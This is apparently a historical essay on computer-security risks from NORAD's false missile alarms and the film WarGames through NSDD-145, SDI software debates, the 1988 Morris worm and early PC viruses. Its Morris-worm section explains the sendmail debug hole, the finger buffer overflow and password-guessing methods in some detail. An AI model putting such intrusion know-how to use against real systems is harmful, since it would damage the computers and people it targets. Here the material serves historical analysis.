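The chip cost 46 cents. NORAD afterwards gave its officers a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the format of attack messages to check its lines. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. According to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate site so that nobody would have to test software on the live system. It is worrying that nobody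 had taken such obvious precautions before.

The best-known story from these alarms may be partly wrong. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. He called off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. Odom's notes, published in 2020, leave some doubt about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms.

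Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had not been close to war at all, because people had judged correctly when the machinery failed. GAO was more concerned. Its auditors wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and in testimony four years later it said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have ended worse during a confrontation with Moscow or a Soviet missile test.

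The senators seem right about those days, but their explanation, that people corrected the machine, leaves out how they did it. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see data that came straight from some of the sensors, without passing through NORAD's computers. Without that data, they would not have been much of a safeguard against a faulty display.

They also had time to check, but some strategists wanted to use that time to launch. By 1979 the American war plan included a new option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way, before they could be destroyed in their silos. That autumn Odom objected, in a memorandum released by the National Security Archive (2019), that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

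The 147 possible threats support his point. There were about 98 a year, and none was an attack. Someone who put the chance of a Soviet surprise attack as high as one per cent a year should therefore have given any single alarm about one chance in ten thousand of being real, before any further check. In a crisis an attack would be more likely, so officers would have more reason to believe any alarm, including a false one.

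### *WarGames* and the 414s

In the film *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager accidentally causes a false alarm of a Soviet nuclear attack. David Lightman wants to play an unreleased computer game, so he has his home computer dial telephone numbers one by one until another computer answers. He guesses the password, "Joshua", and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer belongs to NORAD, whose officers mistake its simulation for a real attack. The military has also put this computer in charge of launching the missiles, after too many crews refused to turn their keys in a drill.

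A simulation really had appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979, though no hacker was involved. The film's telephone call was plausible too. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped to design software for NORAD, whether anyone could dial in. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports his answer that the computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. This suggests that a stranger might have got in, but not that one could have started a war, because people still had to turn the keys. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the writers over drinks that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop, and that he liked the film's message.

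The 414s, the Milwaukee teenagers whom Thompson mentioned in his lecture, were already breaking into computers as Lightman does. They took their name from the city's telephone area code. According to Kalat's *Nervous System*, on 9 May 1983, weeks before the film opened, an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, began receiving messages from a user named DEMO. The user did not seem to know what system he was on and asked what games it had. The 414s got into many computers with standard passwords that were printed in the manuals and that administrators had never changed.

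On the day *WarGames* opened, the 414s entered a computer at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York, where both the username and the password were "test". They tried to delete the log of their visit but deleted payment records instead, at a cost of about $1,500. The FBI put a *Star Trek* game on the system, waited for them to come back and play it, and traced the calls to their bedrooms. Prosecutors had trouble finding a law that the 414s had broken. Neal Patrick, who was seventeen, received immunity and testified before a House committee on 26 September.

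Stephanie Schulte, a historian of media, calls the reaction to *WarGames* a "media panic". Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, quotes her account that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen. In a passage reproduced by ckunzelman (2016), in *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision*, Schulte writes that home computers were selling well but few owners had modems, so most Americans learned about networks from films and the news before they used one. She argues that the public came to see the network as a teenager, gifted but in need of discipline. *Stephanie Ricker Schulte, Cached*, a review of her book by Chu (2014), gives the example of Bill Nelson, a member of Congress who saw hacking as a creative skill that the country could put to better use.

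"Panic" is a fair word for the alarm about teenage hackers. The 414s had done $1,500 of damage at the hospital, yet people were discussing them alongside a world war. A test program and a cheap chip had caused the actual false alarms, and no law against hacking would have prevented either. The fear did have some basis, because a boy looking for games had explored a computer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a foreign spy could have used the same standard passwords. The news coverage focused too much on the hackers and should have paid more attention to the administrators.

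*WarGames* also led the public to associate hackers with nuclear weapons. In the film, software is dangerous because somebody has connected it to missiles. Officials who later warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" described a disaster on the same scale that didn't involve missiles.

### From Reagan's question to NSDD-145

Ronald Reagan had known Lasker's parents in Hollywood, and Lasker arranged for him to see *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting on arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think." In Kaplan's account, the question led to fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended on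 17 September 1984 when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of telecommunications and computers.

Participants remember the first part of this well, though their accounts differ slightly. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Camp David, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that Nancy Reagan asked the question first. The president's doctor replied that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which Lightman uses the ring from a drinks can to make a free call from a payphone.

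It is harder to establish whether the question produced the directive. An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. The officer who filled in the sheet wrote that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The officer added that including computers had greatly widened the policy and that the NSA's role was already controversial, but did not mention the film, hackers or Reagan's question.

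These dates are compatible with Kaplan's account, since the group met less than three months after the question and its main addition to the old policy was the subject of the film. The dates fit equally well with an agency that wanted to extend its authority and saw an opportunity to do so. The 414s were also in the news that August.

Kaplan himself provides some of the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst. He could answer within a week because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could someday do the same to American ones. Ware had warned in a paper of April 1967, before the Arpanet existed, that anyone with certain skills could get into a shared network and look through its files. He then led a Pentagon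 study of the problem, published in 1970. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. Ware also advised the screenwriters, so the film Reagan saw partly repeated warnings that Ware, a government adviser, had been making for sixteen years.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity, compared Kaplan with Schulte in an online discussion that began with Alper (2016), in *“Please Read the Article”?*. He found it unclear in both accounts whether the film led officials to make a policy they would not otherwise have made or only gave them a handy way to talk about one. The second seems more likely for NSDD-145, because officials already knew of the threat and had the old policy and an agency that wanted the job. Still, the film probably got the president's attention years earlier than another RAND report would have, which matters a good deal in a government.

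The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) is mostly about spies. It says that foreign nations were extensively exploiting electronic systems, and that "terrorist groups and criminal elements" could do so as well. This is an early mention of terrorists in presidential policy on computers, but the harm it describes is the loss of secrets. The released text does not mention teenagers, accidental war, or attacks that kill people.

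### The laws of 1984, 1986 and 1987

The film played a more direct part in criminal law. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) recounts that members of Congress watched clips of it at their hearings. A House committee's report described its scenes of automatic dialling as realistic. But the idea of a computer crime law predated the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977, which failed, and Florida had passed its own law in 1978. The 1983 hearings added an example of why a federal law might be needed, a boy whom the FBI had caught but could hardly charge with anything.

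Six bills followed the hearings. None passed on its own, but Congress included parts of them in the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of October 1984. The new offences covered only unauthorised entry into a computer to obtain defence secrets or financial records, and tampering with a government machine.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 went further, covering intruders who damaged computers belonging to the government or banks, or who reached a machine in another state, if they caused losses of at least $1,000 or interfered with medical care. The Senate committee's report on the bill described how the 414s could have changed the radiation doses of patients at Sloan-Kettering. That hospital break-in seems to have influenced this part of the law more than the fictional one at NORAD. Prosecutors later used the act against Robert Morris for his 1988 worm.

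NSDD-145 made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of every computer in the country, including business and personal ones, but the released text doesn't support so broad a claim. The NSA could examine government systems after telling the heads of the departments concerned, while private companies were to receive encouragement and advice. An undated White House draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, would have given the NSA more power by letting its director approve the standards that the Commerce Department issued for federal computers. The final version gave that power to a committee of cabinet officers and other senior officials.

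The committee system did operate, although MEL Magazine says privacy objections prevented it. In October 1986 it issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986). Critics feared that national security officials would use this category to control ordinary information, and the White House withdrew the policy the next spring. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, championed by Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for unclassified federal computers and left the NSA to advise. Congress's auditors had been friendlier to the directive. In GAO's testimony on the bill, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), they said that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The main dispute was over whether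 intelligence officials should run the civilian government's computer security.

### Could anyone trust software with a nuclear war?

In March 1983, three months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to shoot missiles down with weapons on the ground and in space. Computers would have to find thousands of objects, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target, and check whether it had hit, all within about half an hour. An early official study estimated that this would take six to ten million lines of software. NORAD's system, which only had to warn of an attack, already had 84 computers and over ten million instructions, and according to the GAO it was five years behind schedule.

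On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, one of the best-known researchers in software engineering, resigned from the panel that advised SDI on computing. The panel paid him $1,000 a day. He argued that nobody could build the software SDI needed and have good reason to trust it, and gave his reasons in eight short essays, published together that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft and said that he had no objection to defence work as such.

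Engineers can trust a bridge after a limited number of tests because bridges behave continuously. If one holds a forty-ton lorry, it will hold a thirty-ton one. Programs don't behave this way, because a single wrong character can leave one working for a million inputs and failing completely on the next. Testing every case is also impossible. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Parnas argued that, in practice, large programs become reliable only as people use them, find the errors and repair them.

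SDI could not have that period of use. Its designers would not know what the Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, because the Soviets would try to surprise them. They could not stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and programmers would have no time to fix errors during a real one. A mathematical proof would not help either, since it shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a correct specification for SDI.

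Parnas argued that Americans would not dare give up their own missiles because they could never be confident the system would work, and that the Soviets would build more missiles because they could not be confident it would fail. His argument depended only on this doubt, not on certainty that the system would fail.

The panel he had left, the Eastport group, replied in December 1985. It agreed that one huge, centrally controlled program was a bad idea and blamed the early designs for assuming one. It recommended many battle stations that could each fight nearly alone, so that an error in one would not disable the rest. If three layers of defence each miss a tenth of the warheads that reach them, and the layers fail independently, one warhead in a thousand gets through. Other supporters of SDI said even an imperfect shield would make a Soviet first strike too uncertain to attempt. Solomon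 Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories told the Senate that the telephone network already had most of the qualities SDI needed.

The telephone comparison is weak, because millions of people test that network every day and engineers repair it while it runs. The case for separate stations is better and answered part of the criticism, but Parnas replied that stations would need each other's data to track targets and tell warheads from decoys, and that each station's software alone would be a very large project. If all three layers use the same wrong description of a decoy, a warhead that gets past one may get past them all, and the figure of one in a thousand is invalid. The argument about a leaky shield may be sound, but accepting it means giving up Reagan's stated aim of making the missiles useless.

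Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, applied similar reasoning to weapons that already existed. His paper *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) reviewed the NORAD alarms and the ways careful engineers still make mistakes. One source of error is a situation that nobody thought of. In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Backup equipment would not have prevented this, because a second radar of the same design would have picked up the same echoes. Borning concluded that neither superpower should rely on a policy of launching on warning, because nobody could show that the warning computers were reliable enough.

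He was especially concerned that the two sides' systems could act on each other. Each side watched the other for signs that it was preparing to attack, so a false alarm that sent American bombers to their runways could cause real alarm in Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, when reporters asked the Pentagon about this in 1980, an official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do". The Soviet Union was developing Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders partly automatically if Soviet leaders stopped responding, though a few officers in a bunker would still make the final decision.

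Borning belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group grew out of a 1981 e-mail discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where the worms had run, and became a formal organisation in 1983. It opposed launch on warning and helped organise a debate on SDI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 1985, where Parnas spoke. Its members followed the atomic scientists in warning about their own field, but they warned more about the limits of their skill than about its power.

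James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (October 1984) gave the public a simpler version of the danger. The American military hands its nuclear forces to a network of defence computers, which becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors. The computer in *WarGames*, by contrast, works out that nobody can win and stops. Parnas and Borning feared that a computer would follow faulty instructions exactly, not that it would have aims of its own.

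The same worries helped to direct research, though the NSA and the armed forces had started some of it earlier. In August 1983 the NSA's computer security centre published criteria for "trusted" systems, known as the Orange Book for its cover. The book graded computers by how well they protected secrets. For the highest grade, designers had to state their security rules mathematically and prove that the design obeyed them. This requirement brought funding and a purpose to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs and designs. But the intended rules were those of the Bell-LaPadula model, and Cohen's virus of July 1984 had spread without breaking any of them. A system with the highest grade could still pass on a virus or a false alarm.

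Other researchers tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as the hope for separate defences required. In the best-known experiment, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities work separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program. The program was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than would be expected if they failed independently, because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult places. Several versions may still be safer than one, but nobody can calculate the risk that all of them fail by simply multiplying their failure rates, as the arithmetic for three layers of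 missile defence does.

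## 1988 and 1989: the Morris worm and the first emergency response teams

By the autumn of 1988 the Internet connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. Roughly three-quarters ran some version of Unix, so many had the same faults. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that used those faults to spread. It destroyed no files, but by morning it had made many American research computers unusable.

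Morris's father, also called Robert Morris, was chief scientist of the NSA's computer security centre. In testimony to Congress in 1983, he had compared this sort of computer misuse to "stealing a car for the purpose of joyriding".

### The night of 2 November

Morris was in upstate New York, but he started the worm on a machine at MIT to hide where it came from. The time of release is uncertain. A government chronology has the worm running at Cornell by 5 p.m. Eastern time, while *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith 1989), a summary of the university's own inquiry, puts the release shortly after 7:26 p.m. The later time seems more likely. The government chronology has the worm reaching the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 p.m. Eastern, but this is probably an unconverted Pacific time, since Donn Seeley, a computer scientist at the University of Utah,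 lists the same infection at 6:24 p.m. Pacific (9:24 p.m. Eastern).

By 9 p.m. Eastern the worm was at Stanford. At 10:04 it entered the machine that linked the University of California at Berkeley to outside networks, and two staff members soon noticed an unusual load. The worm reached Princeton half an hour later and an Army weapons laboratory before midnight. By 11:40 the Berkeley staff had worked out two of its methods and were switching off network services.

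The main computer science machine at Utah caught the worm at 11:49 p.m. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* tracks the infection there by the "load average", the number of jobs waiting for the processor. At that time of night it was normally between 0.5 and 2, and anything above 20 made the machine painfully slow. The load was 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01. At 1:06, 77 minutes after the first infection, the machine reached its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the worms at 1:20. By 1:41 new ones had pushed the load to 27, so he shut the machine down. When it came back up, the load climbed to 37 while he was still killing worms.

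Warnings had trouble getting through because they used the network that the worm was clogging and that frightened administrators were disconnecting. At about 2:30 a.m. Peter Yee, a researcher working with the Berkeley group, told a mailing list that they were under attack. An hour later, after a phone call from Morris, his friend Andy Sudduth at Harvard anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm. The message took almost two days to arrive because a gateway on its route was shut. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a repair for the mail program just before 6 a.m. At Purdue, Spafford could not read it because his machines were too overloaded to display his mail. He assumed a familiar hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart.

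The repair closed only one of the holes. Another Berkeley programmer worked out how the worm attacked the finger program at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, but his colleagues didn't read his message for twelve hours. People at Purdue found the same thing that evening, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. The Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, long after the worm had crossed them.

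By Thursday night, programmers at Purdue had found a remedy that required no repair: an administrator could stop the worm from building its program by creating a directory called "sh" in the place where it assembled itself. Teams at MIT and Berkeley worked through the night to translate the worm back into readable code and finished by 9 a.m. on Friday. Some forty Unix experts happened to be in Berkeley for an annual workshop, which helped the work there but meant they were away from their own machines. On Saturday the *New York Times* named Morris. Most sites were back on the network by the following Tuesday, though monitors still recorded stray attempts at infection in early December.

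### Four ways in

The worm's first way in was sendmail, the program that most of these Unix machines used to exchange mail. To help with testing, sendmail had a debug option that let a sender put commands where the recipient's name should go, and the receiving machine would run them. Many suppliers shipped the program with the option switched on. Eric Allman, who wrote sendmail, told Seeley that two features had caused the hole, each innocent by itself but "deadly when combined (kind of like binary nerve gas)". Binary nerve gas is a chemical weapon whose ingredients become lethal only when they mix. Allman was joking about the mechanism, not predicting casualties, but he compared it to a weapon of mass destruction less than three weeks after the worm.

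The finger program gives people on other machines information about a user, such as a full name or telephone extension. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but did not check that the request would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 bytes overwrote the stored address where the computer would continue when the program finished. The new address pointed back into the request, where the worm had placed its own instructions. The computer ran them, which gave the worm a command line. This worked only on VAX computers. The finger program crashed on the Sun-3, the other type of computer the worm could infect, although Spafford says that suitable code would have taken only hours to write.

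The worm also guessed passwords. Unix stored them in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read. Nobody knew how to unscramble them, but a program could scramble a guess in the same way and check whether the results matched. The worm tried the account name, forwards, backwards and doubled, and the user's own names, then a list of 432 likely words, and then the computer's dictionary. Some sites reported that it had broken more than half their passwords. Its scrambling routine could test one guess against all 271 accounts at Utah in under six seconds, while the standard routine took 54. Some of the best guesses came from a published paper on Unix security that Morris's father co-wrote.

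A cracked password often worked on other machines because people reused their passwords. Users could also list "trusted" computers from which they could log in without a password, and the worm read those lists and tried to break into the computers on them.

Once the worm had a way into a computer, it sent a 99-line program, which the computer compiled and ran. This program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm. The new copy took the name of an ordinary Unix program, deleted its files from the disk, and began looking for other computers.

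### Why so many machines stopped

The worm stopped machines by reinfecting them repeatedly, since each copy took a share of the processor. It contained no instructions to delete or change files.

Morris had expected this problem. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he had each new copy check whether the machine already had one. He then worried that programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines always report that they had a copy, so he made it ignore that report one time in seven.

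When two copies of the worm met on one machine, the code that Seeley and Spafford analysed picked one at random to quit. One new copy in seven never checked for others and so could never be picked. At that rate, a computer that the worm entered 140 times would collect about 20 permanent copies. A copy picked to quit first had to try more than ten words from its password list, which took at least a quarter of an hour, and in that time it attacked at least eight other machines. New copies also had no record of the computers their parent copies had infected, so they attacked the machines they had come from. On a busy machine the check for other copies often failed, which added to the overload by leaving more copies that would never quit.

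Restarting a computer killed every copy of the worm on it. Morris had relied on this, because people usually restarted their machines every week or two, but at Utah the worm was back within minutes. He had misjudged the rate of reinfection, an error he might have found by running a simulation or testing the worm on a few isolated machines. When the Xerox researchers were surprised by their own worm, they could send it a command to stop, but Morris's worm had no such command, so he could only ask Sudduth to warn people.

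### How many machines, and how much money

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is based on weak evidence. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to all 60,000 on the Internet, although other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford's figure of under 5 per cent is consistent with that. No official count exists because nobody was in charge of the whole Internet.

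The same Harvard researcher put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated theirs at $72,500 and $100,000. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security expert, had suggested $2 million soon after the attack, as Galperin (1988) reported in *Computer `Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile*. An industry estimate of $96 million, or $16,000 for each of 6,000 machines, also circulated. Cornell's commission dismissed it as grossly exaggerated and self-serving, according to Geymont (1989) in *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*.

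Nearly all the cost was staff time, much of it spent on precautions. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent 500 working hours on the worm, which had attacked only one or two of its computers, according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Managers at another institution were so frightened that they erased every disk that had been online. Researchers elsewhere waited days for their mail, missed deadlines and lost work in progress, but the worm did not kill anyone or permanently damage a computer.

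Experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it quietly altered them. They were right that getting in was the hard part and that a destructive command would have been easy to add. It is less clear how much the worm could have destroyed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Arpanet, argued in a memorandum that the worm usually had too few privileges to do more than "moderate damage", and that a properly configured system would have protected users' files. Seeley was less confident, because programmers had since found several other flaws that the worm could have used to wreck a system completely. Many administrators had evidently not configured their systems properly, so his pessimism seems justified for a good number of sites.

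Even a destructive version of the worm would have struck mainly research computers. The worm never reached classified or operational military systems, which had no connection to the Internet. Denning (1989) cautioned that an attack on an open network revealed little about the closed ones that ran critical operations. The worm had shown that a program could spread across a country faster than experts could remove it, but not that such a program could stop the electricity, the telephones or the air traffic. Still, people who warned about software could now start from an actual event, which was much more persuasive than a novel, and ask what a slightly different program would have done.

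The DARPA memorandum also noted that the worm's password routine used the federal encryption standard, so the worm itself might be subject to export controls. The United States then treated encryption exports much like arms exports, which meant that a program one student had written in a few weeks might have counted as something like a weapon.

### Intent, punishment and the trial

Computer scientists began arguing about Morris's motives before he had said anything in public. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, implied that the worm was a prank. Friends of Morris called it an experiment that had gone wrong, a view that eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* still reported years later. Spafford objected that nobody could determine the motive from the code. The lack of destructive commands suggested to him that Morris had not meant to destroy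 data, since he clearly had the skill to do so. But starting the worm required a complicated command, and the worm took steps to avoid capture, so Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had released it by accident or had not meant it to spread. Seeley found careless bugs, which would be consistent with an unfinished version escaping early. But he also found evidence that Morris had abused a machine that MIT left open to visitors and had apparently deleted a log there, and he concluded that any innocence lay with the research community.

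Opinions on what Morris deserved ranged from prison to a reward. Some people wanted to punish the suppliers and operators of the machines instead, for carelessness. Spafford compared this to blaming the victim of arson for not building her house of fireproof metal. The comparison fits the many sites that had bought ready-made systems and had nobody able to repair them, but it is less apt for the suppliers who had left the debug option on. Berkeley had also received a warning about the finger program that May, after students at Santa Cruz apparently broke in through a similar fault, but had not seen how serious it was.

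Cornell's commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". It rejected the idea that Morris had done a service by exposing Unix's flaws, which were already well known, and remarked that society does not condone burglary on the grounds that it makes people think about locks. It was less critical of his failure to report the flaws beforehand, because universities and suppliers disagreed about whether reporting helped defenders or intruders, and his teachers had given him no clear guidance. The commission had the impression that most computer scientists wanted some punishment, but not one that would ruin his career. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, the commission considered the worm neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal.

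Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but a conviction was far from certain. GAO had pointed out that no court had tested the act on such a program, and that the act did not define "access" or say whether merely slowing a computer prevented its "authorized use". A federal jury convicted Morris, who could have gone to prison for five years. In May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

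Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm, and that as a legitimate user of several computers on the Internet he had at most exceeded his authority. The Second Circuit rejected both arguments in 1991. The 1984 act had used the word "knowingly" twice, once for entering a computer and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a single "intentionally", next to the words about entering a computer, and the judges took this to mean that the damage need not be deliberate. They also held that Morris had no authority to use the mail and finger programs as he did, because he had used them to get into other people's machines rather than to send mail or look up a user.

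The long argument about his motive therefore hardly mattered in law. Someone who deliberately entered a computer without permission was responsible even for losses he never meant to cause. This rule is harsh on someone whose experiment fails, but people who write self-replicating programs are likely to misjudge their effects. The commission's hope for his career came true. According to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*, Morris became a professor at MIT, where he had released the worm, and a partner in the investment firm Y Combinator.

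### CERT and the missing research

On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to work out what had happened. They agreed that the worm had been beaten, with little help from the government, by an "old boy network" of Unix programmers who knew and could telephone one another. Other sites had done much worse. Los Alamos, for example, had no Unix expert, received contradictory repairs second-hand and could not tell which to trust. The participants asked for a national centre to which anyone could report an attack, and for a bank of telephone lines with recorded repair instructions in case the next worm brought down the whole computer network.

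A team of senior defence officials met about a week later. They believed that a few talented people and the nature of the worm had saved the department from "a major catastrophe". They wanted a centre staffed day and night, a review of the weaknesses of all major networks, and more research. DARPA had proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", led by generals and admirals and staffed by elite programmers. DARPA also wanted the team to deal with rumours. In May 1988, people on the network had made enormous preparations after hearing that a virus was about to strike, but it turned out to be a hoax.

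On 13 December DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Spafford attributes it partly to another break-in, on 29 November, after which the military cut its network off again and told the public this was a test. The break-in may have hastened the announcement, but GAO dates CERT's founding to mid-November, before the break-in. CERT had a central staff of five and could call on more than a hundred specialists. It could advise computer owners but not give them orders. The Department of Energy began setting up a similar centre at Livermore in February 1989.

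DARPA's announcement compared the problem to biological viruses, which also require an organised response from a community of experts. CERT collected reports of outbreaks and passed on remedies, which made it much closer to a public health service than to the arms control that the atomic scientists had worked for.

More than a month after the worm, several suppliers had still not repaired the two programs it had exploited. One large supplier told GAO that a single repair could require about twelve versions, and that sending it to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Publishing a repair also alerted intruders to the flaw. Berkeley distributed a repair for a file-transfer program in October 1988, and over the next two months intruders exploited the flaw at sites that had not received or installed the repair. GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group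 responsible for security across the whole Internet. The adviser's office declined, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

GAO also found that DARPA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the NSA's computer security centre all funded a good deal of research on computer security, but it found no project aimed specifically at viruses. An NSA analyst had called for such research around 1985. The NSA's centre knew about viruses largely from simple examples on personal computers, and it was only beginning to study attacks on networks. GAO did not make a complete inventory, so it may have missed some work, particularly if it was secret.

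Existing research covered encryption, smart cards, the Kerberos system for proving identity over a network, and formal verification. Some of this would have helped against Morris's worm, especially its password guessing. But Internet users told GAO that the Defense Department had always cared more about keeping data secret than about keeping it unaltered. Cohen had exploited that weakness in 1984. DARPA conceded in its memorandum that a worm could probably spread even among computers with the highest security grade. The grade applied to the core of the operating system, while the worm had entered through the mail and finger programs, which ran outside it.

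## 1986 to 1996: viruses as disease and as life

Morris's worm could spread only over a network, and in 1988 few people outside universities, laboratories and the armed forces were connected to one. Most computer owners who encountered a self-replicating program in these years got a virus from a floppy disk. Brain, which two brothers in Pakistan wrote in 1986, was the first virus to become common on the IBM PC, and it did little damage. According to BBVA OpenMind, the brothers wanted to punish people who used pirated copies of their software, and they put their contact details in the virus so that victims could ask them for a cure.

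Brain copied itself into the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. Many PCs had no hard disk, so people started them from one floppy and then inserted others, which Brain infected. In October 1987 it appeared on several dozen disks at the University of Delaware. In *Fighting Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues call this the first well-documented case of a virus spreading "in the wild", although Elk Cloner had spread on the Apple II five years earlier. Jerusalem, found in that city in December 1987, infected program files. Stoned, from 1989, infected boot sectors and occasionally displayed the message "Your PC is now Stoned!"

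### "The AIDS of the computer world"

Around 1988, newspapers writing about such programs began to replace military words with medical ones, according to Casilli's *A History of Virulence* (2010), which examined 654 English-language articles and agency reports from 1985 to 1990. In the earlier ones, hackers "attacked" and "invaded" systems and planted "logic bombs". One article urged managers to call in security experts as they would call a doctor for a serious illness. Companies sold anti-virus programs under names such as Data Physician, AntiDote and Flushot.

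When people compared computer viruses to a disease, they usually meant AIDS, which doctors could not cure. After the Morris worm, the Associated Press quoted security experts who compared safe computing to safe sex. In 1989 Wally Herger, a member of Congress, told the House Judiciary Committee that some people called an attack on the Arpanet "the AIDS of the computer world". The historians Mulvin and McKinney, who quote Herger, found the same comparison throughout the following decade, up to a 1999 report in which the National Research Council likened data sharing on open networks to the spread of AIDS. Virus writers also named programs AIDS, AIDS II and CyberAIDS.

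The comparison with disease described how viruses spread fairly well, since anyone who used a borrowed floppy disk was exposed to every computer the disk had been in. But it described the harm very poorly, because most victims lost only some time and a few files. Journalists made the harm seem more like that of a disease by publishing stories about hospitals. A scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, warned one newspaper that a virus could infect important research data, but the article later mentioned that the hospital kept printed copies and that its research computers were not connected to anything. Another newspaper reported, without naming the hacker or the hospital, that a hacker had doubled the drug doses of every intensive-care patient at a Los Angeles hospital and that staff had noticed in time.

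The change from military to medical vocabulary that Casilli dates to 1988 may have happened largely because the subject changed. He searched for articles with the terms "hacker", "hacking" and "computer crime", not "virus". Before 1988 such articles were mostly about break-ins, which writers naturally describe in military terms, and afterwards many were about viruses, for which medical terms come naturally. Dembart's 1984 comparison with germ warfare was both medical and military.

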